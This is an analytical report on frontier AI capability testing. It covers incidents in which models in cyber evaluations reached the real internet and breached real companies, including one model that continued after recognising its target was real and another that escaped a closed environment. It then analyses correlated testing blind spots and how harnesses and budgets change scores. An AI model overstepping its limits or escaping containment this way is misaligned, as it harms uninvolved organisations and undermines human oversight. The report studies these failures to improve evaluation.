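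One of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Its engineers gave the company a fictional name and didn't notice that the name matched a real web domain. The test machines had a live internet connection, although the labs had told their models there was none. The models stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but in a handful they broke into the real company's site.

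On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had entered real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different organisation and a different Claude model, and the earliest dated from April.

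In the most serious incident, four runs of Opus 4.7 reached a real company that shared the fictional target's name and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, an unreleased research model failed to reach its simulated target, then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

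On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular that its models had reached the internet during these tests. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done the same. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model had compromised a website with the same name as the target in Irregular's challenge. Meta confirmed a case in early August, and Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said the breaches involving all four labs were part of the same issue.

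### Which incidents had the same cause

Irregular's phrase "the same issue" covers two faults, the open connection and the fictional name that matched a real one. They didn't both contribute to every incident.

| Incident | Unintended connection at Irregular | Real company with the target's name |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 (four runs) | yes | yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 (one run) | yes | no |
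| Anthropic, research model (one run) | yes | no |
| OpenAI | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | not disclosed in detail |
| Google | yes, by Irregular's account | not disclosed in detail |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | no | no |
| Mythos 5 in a UK AISI test | no | no |

The last two incidents were separate. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. In the test where Mythos 5 attacked real software developers, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI also described an episode involving its own models at UK AISI, which the institute detected on 28 July and contained within about an hour. These cases show that Irregular was not the only evaluator with containment problems, but they don't increase the number of labs affected by Irregular's faults.

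Irregular attributes the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario. The Record notes that Irregular gave no total count and called the cases "not materially separate incidents". Irregular and Anthropic agree about the internet connection, so that is the safest thing to call the common cause, since the matching name explains only some of the break-ins.

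### A failure of containment

The incidents are not evidence that any lab underestimated its model. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even if every affected run had been wrongly scored as a failure, the average score would have fallen by less than 0.01 percentage points. The break-ins also did not reveal a surprising skill. Irregular describes the site in its main scenario as poorly protected and within reach of most frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes a similar press report about Gemini, which guessed one password and found two sets of credentials in a public repository.

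The incidents show that a fault in one small firm's set-up can affect tests at four competing labs and last for months. The earliest was in April, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked the connection before testing and read the logs more closely. Irregular explains that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design, and that the break-ins usually came hundreds of steps into a run.

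A fault that only lowered scores would probably be harder to find. These break-ins left traces in the logs and victims who could have complained, although the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. If a model fails because of a missing tool or a badly written instruction, the failure looks ordinary in the log, and each lab gets a low but plausible score that gives it no reason to search 141,006 runs.

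The same fault also affected the models differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether the target was real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to compare the models, but they are a reason not to assume that a flaw in a shared environment shifts every model's result by the same amount.

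### Would cutting off the internet lower scores?

Irregular's response to the incidents could affect measured ability more than the incidents did. According to one unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. In its own account, Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential for realism, because real attackers use the internet and scenarios without it "lose fidelity".

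Closing the internet connection during tests could plausibly lower every client's scores at once. A model with internet access can look up a program's documentation, check for known flaws and download tools. Without it, the model has to rely on what it remembers and what the tester has installed. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks require looking something up, and that four labs' models would solve 15, 12, 4 and none of them with a connection. Closing the connection then lowers their scores by 15, 12, 4 and 0 points. All the tests become less realistic in the same way, but the model that uses the internet best loses the most points, so its developer is most likely to miss that it has crossed a threshold.

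Several facts suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic reports that most of its hacking tests run without a connection, and the labs had told the models in the affected tests that they had no connection, so few runs can have depended on one. Evaluators can copy manuals and tools into a closed environment. Irregular also usually tests an older model alongside the new one, and comparing them is still informative if both work offline. But the comparison wouldn't show how far the new model is from a threshold that assumes an attacker with a connection.

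The labs' own tests may not make up the difference. After its review, Anthropic halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Google DeepMind's version of RE-Bench already leaves out the tasks that need an internet connection. Neither Irregular nor its clients have published scores from before and after the change, so its effect is unknown. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without controlled access would measure the effect.

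### What a shared evaluator can notice

Working for several labs also gives an evaluator knowledge that none of its clients has. It sees which tasks one company's model fails and another's completes, and it can apply a technique that worked on one model to another. OpenAI learned on 29 July, through Irregular, of a discovery that Anthropic had made on 24 July. Globes reports that Meta also learned of its case from the firm. If Irregular had served only Anthropic, the other three labs would have had to find their own incidents. The warning concerned containment, but an evaluator could pass on news of an overlooked ability in the same way.

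Outsiders have also corrected how a lab measures ability. Assessors reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss over several weeks and pointed out gaps that mattered to the decision, which led OpenAI to change its final fine-tuning process. OpenAI doesn't say whether the assessors drew on work for other labs, so the example is clearer evidence for outside review than for sharing a reviewer.

Confidentiality limits how much an evaluator can pass on. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI class an evaluator's own work product as confidential and allow its use only in work for OpenAI or approved non-commercial research. Read literally, these terms would stop a firm that had found a better way to prompt an unreleased OpenAI model from using that method in a paid test for Anthropic. General skill is harder to confine, and Charnock and colleagues list the spread of unwritten knowledge between labs as a security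 risk of shared evaluators. The same knowledge could help a tester find more of the abilities of the next lab's model. Evaluators can test OpenAI's public models independently and publish without its approval, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release them.

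## Why would shared methods make labs miss the same abilities?

A fault in one evaluator's set-up, like the open connection at Irregular, can affect every lab that uses that evaluator. Labs that run their own tests without communicating can also miss the same abilities, if they test in similar ways and some abilities are much harder to find that way than others. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while studying how to make critical software more reliable.

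### Separate teams, same failures

Engineers can protect against bugs by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and using the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates this idea, N-version programming, to 1978 and explains that its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Its appeal is that if two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they fail together on only one input in a million.

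*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why that calculation is usually too optimistic. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so teams tend to fail on the same ones even if they never meet. The paper illustrates this with two similar coins that each land on tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands on tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land on tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 16% and 36%, because both coins face the same condition.

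The result carries over to capability tests if labs take the place of programming teams and abilities take the place of inputs. Let *x* be an ability that all the labs' models have, and let θ(x) be the chance that a lab using a certain method misses it. This is a matter of chance because two labs with the same method still choose different tasks, prompts and numbers of attempts. If they work separately, both miss *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all abilities gives the probability that both labs miss an ability picked at random:

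E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over abilities, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from one ability to another. The first term on the right, (E[θ])², is how often both labs would miss an ability if their misses were independent. A variance is never negative, so both labs miss an ability at least that often, and exactly that often only if every ability is equally hard to find.

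A low average miss rate doesn't make misses independent. Eckhardt and Lee modeled programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, where most inputs cause no trouble and a few are harder. In their calculation, a majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would have cut the rate more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures.

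### Three labs with one method

Suppose several labs use the same testing method. For 90% of abilities, each lab has a 5% chance of missing each one. The other 10% are hard to find with this method, perhaps because they need a long-running harness, and each lab has an 80% chance of missing each of them. On average, each lab misses 12.5% of abilities (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8).

| Number of labs | All miss an ability, if independent | All miss an ability, with this method |
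|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 3.3% |

Shared misses are about 26 times as common with three labs as they would be if the labs' misses were independent, and about a thousand times as common with five. Adding labs helps less and less because nearly all the remaining misses are among the hard abilities.

Each miss is also evidence that the ability is a hard one. After one lab misses an ability, the probability that the ability belongs to the hard tenth rises from 10% to 64%, so a second lab has a 53% chance of missing it too. After two misses, the probability that it belongs to the hard tenth is 97%, and a third lab has a 77% chance of missing it, compared with 12.5% for an ability picked at random. A third lab is therefore unlikely to catch an ability that the first two missed.

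With the same numbers, if better prompts let labs find every easy ability, each lab's average miss rate would fall from 12.5% to 8%, but all three labs would still miss the same 5.1% of abilities. If a better harness instead cut the miss rate for hard abilities from 80% to 50%, the average would fall only to 9.5%, but shared misses would drop to 1.3%. A lab that judged the two improvements by its own average would choose better prompts, even though the better harness would reduce shared misses more.

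Repeating the tests may not help either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a similar problem in machine learning, where several classifiers trained on the same data all misjudge the same case. Retraining can produce a classifier that gets the case right if the errors came from randomness in the training. If the data contain nothing informative about the case, retraining does little, and only new data will help. By analogy, extra attempts can reveal an ability that appears now and then in a given harness, but not one that the harness blocks.

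So far each lab has run its own tests. If two labs instead hire one evaluator who gives both models the same tasks in the same harness, the tests may miss the same abilities in both. At the extreme, the tests miss exactly the same abilities in both models, and the shared miss rate is 12.5% rather than 6.6%. Real models react differently to the same set-up, as they did in the Irregular incidents, so the rate with a shared evaluator would probably fall between those two figures.

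### A method with different weak spots

The difficulty of finding an ability depends on the method as well as on the ability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, make this point about software: change how teams write their programs, and different inputs become the difficult ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989) had built a theory on it, for projects that make teams use different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method, A and B, has its own miss probabilities, and two teams using different methods both fail with probability

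E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to be weak in the same places. It is negative if one tends to be strong where the other is weak, and then the teams fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

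Suppose that method B also misses 12.5% of abilities on average but is weak on a different tenth. If one lab uses A and another uses B, the share of abilities that both miss is 1.0%, compared with 6.6% if both use A and 1.6% if their misses were independent. If three labs use A and one switches to B, the share that all three miss falls from 5.1% to 0.35%. B is no better than A on average, so the whole reduction comes from B's different weak spots.

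This creates a conflict between improving each lab's tests and keeping them different. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar conflict in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Suppose someone improves method A so that it misses 60% of its hard abilities instead of 80%, and the lab using method B switches to it. Each lab's average miss rate falls from 12.5% to 10.5%, but the share of abilities that both labs miss nearly quadruples, from 1.0% to 3.8%.

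### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification, were told not to discuss the project, and chose their own methods, though all of them wrote in Pascal. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

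Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. About 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently, so the observed count was roughly 100 standard deviations too high. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

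Some advocates of N-version programming, most prominently Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, rejected the result. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, which keeps the teams apart and requires their products to differ. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics' own experiments had never tested for independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities. It used a process close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part, yet it also found that failures were not independent.

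Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't show how much stricter rules would reduce common failures, since nobody had compared the two processes on the same problem. They also acknowledged that they had studied only one problem and short programs, so we can't use their tenfold excess to estimate the size of the effect among AI labs. The labs also have nothing like Avizienis's isolation rules, since they exchange testing advice through their industry body.

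The reply adds that many of the faults that made programs fail together seemed unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code. Similarly, one lab could miss an ability because its model refused the task, while another could miss the same ability because its harness lost track of a long session. Someone who compared the two labs' methods to find a common mistake would not find one.

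Extra teams still help. Littlewood and colleagues stress that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, three programs combined by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. Several labs testing separately should likewise find more abilities than a single lab would, but far fewer than if their misses were independent.

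### Why agreement can mislead

Two labs that share testing methods can find mostly the same abilities and still miss the same others. Their overlap seems reassuring by the logic of capture-recapture, a standard statistical method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. A large share suggests that the first catch included most of the population.

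Suppose two labs each find 20 abilities, and 16 are the same. The second lab has found 16 of the first lab's 20, or 80%. If it has also found 80% of all abilities, its 20 imply a total of 25. Together the labs have found 24, so only one seems to be left.

If another 15 abilities never show under the method that both labs use, the true total is 40 and the labs have missed 16. The counts of 20, 20 and 16 don't change, so the estimate is still 25. The estimation method works for animals only if those that avoid the first trap are no more likely than the others to avoid the second.

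The earlier example leads to the same problem, even though no ability in it is completely hidden. The table shows what two labs would find, on average, if there were 100 abilities and each lab missed 12.5% of them.

| How the labs test | Both find | At least one finds | Both miss | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 81.6 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 93.8 |
| Independent misses | 76.6 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 100 |
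| Methods weak on different tenths | 76.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 100.7 |

The two labs that use the same method agree most but find the fewest abilities between them. The estimate of how many they have overlooked is less than half an ability, but the true number is more than six. Agreement alone doesn't show whether two labs' tests are excellent or miss the same abilities. To find out, somebody has to test the same models with a method likely to miss different ones.

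### How alike are the labs' methods?

Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes that all teams use the same method. The AI labs' methods only partly overlap. Most of their named tests differ, but their test agents have similar parts, and none of the labs reports fine-tuning a model to score higher.

What matters is how far their weak spots overlap. Suppose that two labs' methods each have a weak tenth, as before, and that the two tenths partly coincide:

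| Share of the weak tenth in common | Both labs miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One tenth, as by chance | 1.6% |
| Half | 3.8% |
| All | 6.6% |

The number of tests two labs share doesn't show how many abilities they both miss, because that also depends on how each lab runs its tests. Two labs with no test in common could both miss every ability that only fine-tuning reveals, if neither fine-tunes its models for testing. Labs that run the same test could still miss different abilities if one allows many attempts and the other manages long sessions better.

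Measuring the overlap directly is hard. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for even one input would take many independently written programs, which real projects don't have. Five labs are far fewer than the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson also had a reference program for the right answers, but nobody has a full list of what a frontier model can do.

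The averages also depend on which abilities are included and how they are weighted. Software engineers weight each input by how often it occurs in use. Weighting by potential harm would make more sense for dangerous capabilities, but nobody has agreed on the weights. The 5.1% figure understates the problem if the hard tenth includes the most harmful abilities, and overstates it if the hard tenth contains only abilities that no attacker would need.

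### What should count as independent?

Whether labs miss the same abilities "too often" depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The study measured mistakes in models' answers rather than gaps in labs' tests, so it is only an analogy for labs missing the same abilities.

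*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports something similar for forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of older models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. But part of that correlation comes from how the errors are calculated. Each error is a model's forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so a surprising one pushes all three errors in the same direction.

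In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much such findings depend on the baseline. They used data from the same two public leaderboards as Kim and colleagues but added an estimate of each question's difficulty, so two models that both failed on hard questions no longer counted as unusually similar. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

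A second experiment gave a reason to distrust that reassuring result. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated, although they probably share much of their design and training. Their similarity became visible only after the researchers added other companies' models. If similar models all get a question wrong, the question looks hard until a different kind of model gets it right. The paper also proves that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. It therefore advises researchers to decide on theoretical grounds what the baseline may explain, and to check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

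Whether the labs' misses count as correlated also depends on the baseline. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, two labs' misses are independent once the difficulty of each ability is known. A baseline that includes difficulty would therefore show no excess correlation, even though 6.6% of abilities are missed by both labs. That 6.6% is still the right figure for how often a dangerous ability gets past both labs, whatever the cause.

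How much of that 6.6% is due to shared methods depends on what the labs would have missed using different ones. If a second method is weak on a different tenth, both labs would miss 1.0%, so using the same method accounts for 5.6 of the 6.6 percentage points. If the original tenth is hard for every known method, sharing a method accounts for none of them. Abilities that take months of laboratory work to demonstrate may be hard for every method. While all labs test in the same way, their results fit both a weakness in the shared method and a difficulty common to all methods, just as the results for OpenAI's models did when Jo and colleagues looked at them alone.

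### Tests graded by AI models

Correlated errors distort the scores when one AI model grades another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answers were wrong.

For example, suppose that a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge answers 80 correctly, with both correct on 78. Both are wrong on eight questions and, at the 60% rate that Kim and colleagues found, give the same wrong answer to about five of them. The new model scores about 83 instead of 90, because the judge marks 12 of its correct answers wrong and about five of its wrong answers right.

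A lab testing its newest model may well have only older and weaker models to grade it. If several labs use judges that make the same mistakes, their best models will lose points on the same questions, especially the hardest ones. Reliable reference answers reduce these mistakes, as does running the model's code to see whether it works. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers.

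## How much can a better harness, prompt or budget change a result?

Labs that share a weak testing method underestimate their models only by as much as a better method would have raised the scores. Researchers measure this by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the test and comparing the scores. Some found no difference, while one comparison of two harnesses produced a gap of 80 percentage points.

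### How each lever works

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after training and measures the improvements in a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* scores 50 on a test, and a better prompt raises the score to 60. If reaching 60 with the old prompt would require a model trained with a larger amount *C′*, the new prompt's compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means the prompt helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have.

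| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | unchanged |
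| Agent that splits up tasks and keeps a memory | over 10 on a coding test | none | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Prompting changes the text the model reads. Solved examples show it what a good answer looks like. A request to work step by step makes it write down intermediate results, which it can then build on.

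Tools let the model do things other than write text. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads that output before its next step. Extra tools add little if the model can do the same job with the ones it has. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed the file-editing tools from Anthropic's Claude Code harness in one test and the command line in another. Claude Opus 5's result on 45 hard programming tasks changed by at most one task in each test.

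Context management matters once a task produces more text than the model can read at once. A simple harness stops the run at that point or deletes the oldest messages. A better one uses compaction, so that the model can still read a summary of the early work.

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can pick out the successful one. For code, the tester can run the program. For other problems, the tester can take the most common answer or have a second model rate the candidates. A larger inference budget allows more attempts, or a longer single attempt in which the model has time to find a mistake and try another approach.

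Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, for example on worked solutions or human ratings. It typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost. But the benefit can depend on the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, which tested older models, and have little confidence in any single figure. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply, so asking them to think step by step probably helps less than it used to.

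### METR's 2024 study

METR ran an experiment in 2024 to estimate how large a safety margin evaluators should add to their results. The experiment used 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and research questions. Agents were allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and their performance had levelled off by that point.

The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in a basic harness with a command line and Python. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded 30% of the time in the same harness. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant because each figure had a margin of error of six points.

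The jump from 5% to 30% shows how much fine-tuning can matter, but it isn't a good estimate of what labs' tests miss, because labs don't usually base release decisions on a raw model. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version. The eight-point gain is closer to what a lab might miss after competent fine-tuning. METR took this gain as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It had tried only a few techniques, it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and more than half of the suite's weight was on question answering.

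Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of the ReAct loop, did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness with the same model. A tester who uses a ready-made harness could therefore underestimate a model considerably, even if much more work on a decent harness would add little.

### What a larger budget adds

Recent models can make use of far more than 500,000 tokens. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular ran their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many ordinary users could afford runs that reveal abilities a tester with a 10-million limit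 would miss.

The most widely quoted figure comes from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. OpenAI reports in its playbook for evaluators that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance there by "up to 59%", but it doesn't say what the 59% is a percentage of. UK AISI scores one of these ranges, The Last Ones, by how many of 32 steps a model completes. The figure most naturally means 59% more steps, so a model that averaged 10 steps would average about 16 with the larger budget. If it meant percentage points, the model would complete about 19 more steps. "Up to" means that the other models gained less. UK AISI ran several of the models only about five times each with 100 million tokens, so their averages come from few runs.

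Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and these results don't show where it would stop. The model in the example would reach about 22 steps if the next tenfold increase added the same number of steps as the last, or about 25 if it added the same percentage. METR (2026) describes both patterns and argues that when returns don't level off, a score at one level of spending is not a satisfactory measure. It suggests reporting how much each increase in spending adds.

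Small token budgets cut off long tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that models need more tokens for tasks that would take skilled humans longer. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best recent models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

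Results in other subjects are more mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same ReAct-style harness, with compaction, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench's budget gain, which is in the benchmark's own points. The gains in the two columns overlap, so they can't be added together.

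| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
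| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. UK AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and its gain has a spread of 11 points either way.

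The gains from resubmitting need more caution, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a model if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, most scores fell. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who can't tell which answer is right won't get the full gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets that feedback automatically, because the break-in either works or fails.

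### What a model can remember

Some of the largest differences come from whether a harness lets the model keep its earlier work. Results from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, show this effect more precisely than OpenAI's playbook, which gives no figure in its text for how much compaction helped GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record instead of deleting moves, as it does in its own products.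 The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, later found an even larger difference with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with humans.

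| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 35.9 points. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other, perhaps because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't need to reach them again. The higher-scoring harness also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,000 rather than $26,000. A tester who saw 62.7% and only paid for more reasoning would have missed the gain from changing the harness.

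ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all companies' models through the same simple interface and to see whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, so it doesn't regard the lower score as a mistake. But the higher score is the better guide to what a capable user could get from Astra, because OpenAI offers these settings to its customers.

### Swapping one complete harness for another

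Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses that organise the work differently: a ReAct loop; an agent that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater; and an agent that writes a complete plan before it uses any tools. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In each harness, the models had three attempts at each of 139 questions.

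The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role agent. These figures leave out attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap between the best and worst harness from 28 points to 14. The ReAct loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, which may explain some of the difference. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, and a harness that forces a model to plan may help less when the model already reasons by itself.

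Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. They also repeated runs with the same model and harness, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model showed a difference reliably within five points.

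Exceptions tended to involve a particular model in a particular harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long response was cut off. All but one of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

Public leaderboards suggest larger effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a typical model's SWE-bench scores varied by 15.6 points between harnesses. But the entries came from different teams at different times, and even repeat entries of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's SWE-bench Pro scores of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some of these differences may reflect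 how well testers connected the harness to the test. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

### METR's contrary finding

METR measures time horizons mostly with two general-purpose harnesses, the ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the agent acts. Critics suspected that tests with these harnesses understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. METR reported a direct test of this in February 2026.

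It already had time horizons for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It reran the same tasks with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It then read transcripts where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse, to check for technical faults. It also restored credit for some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks, and checked the runs for cheating.

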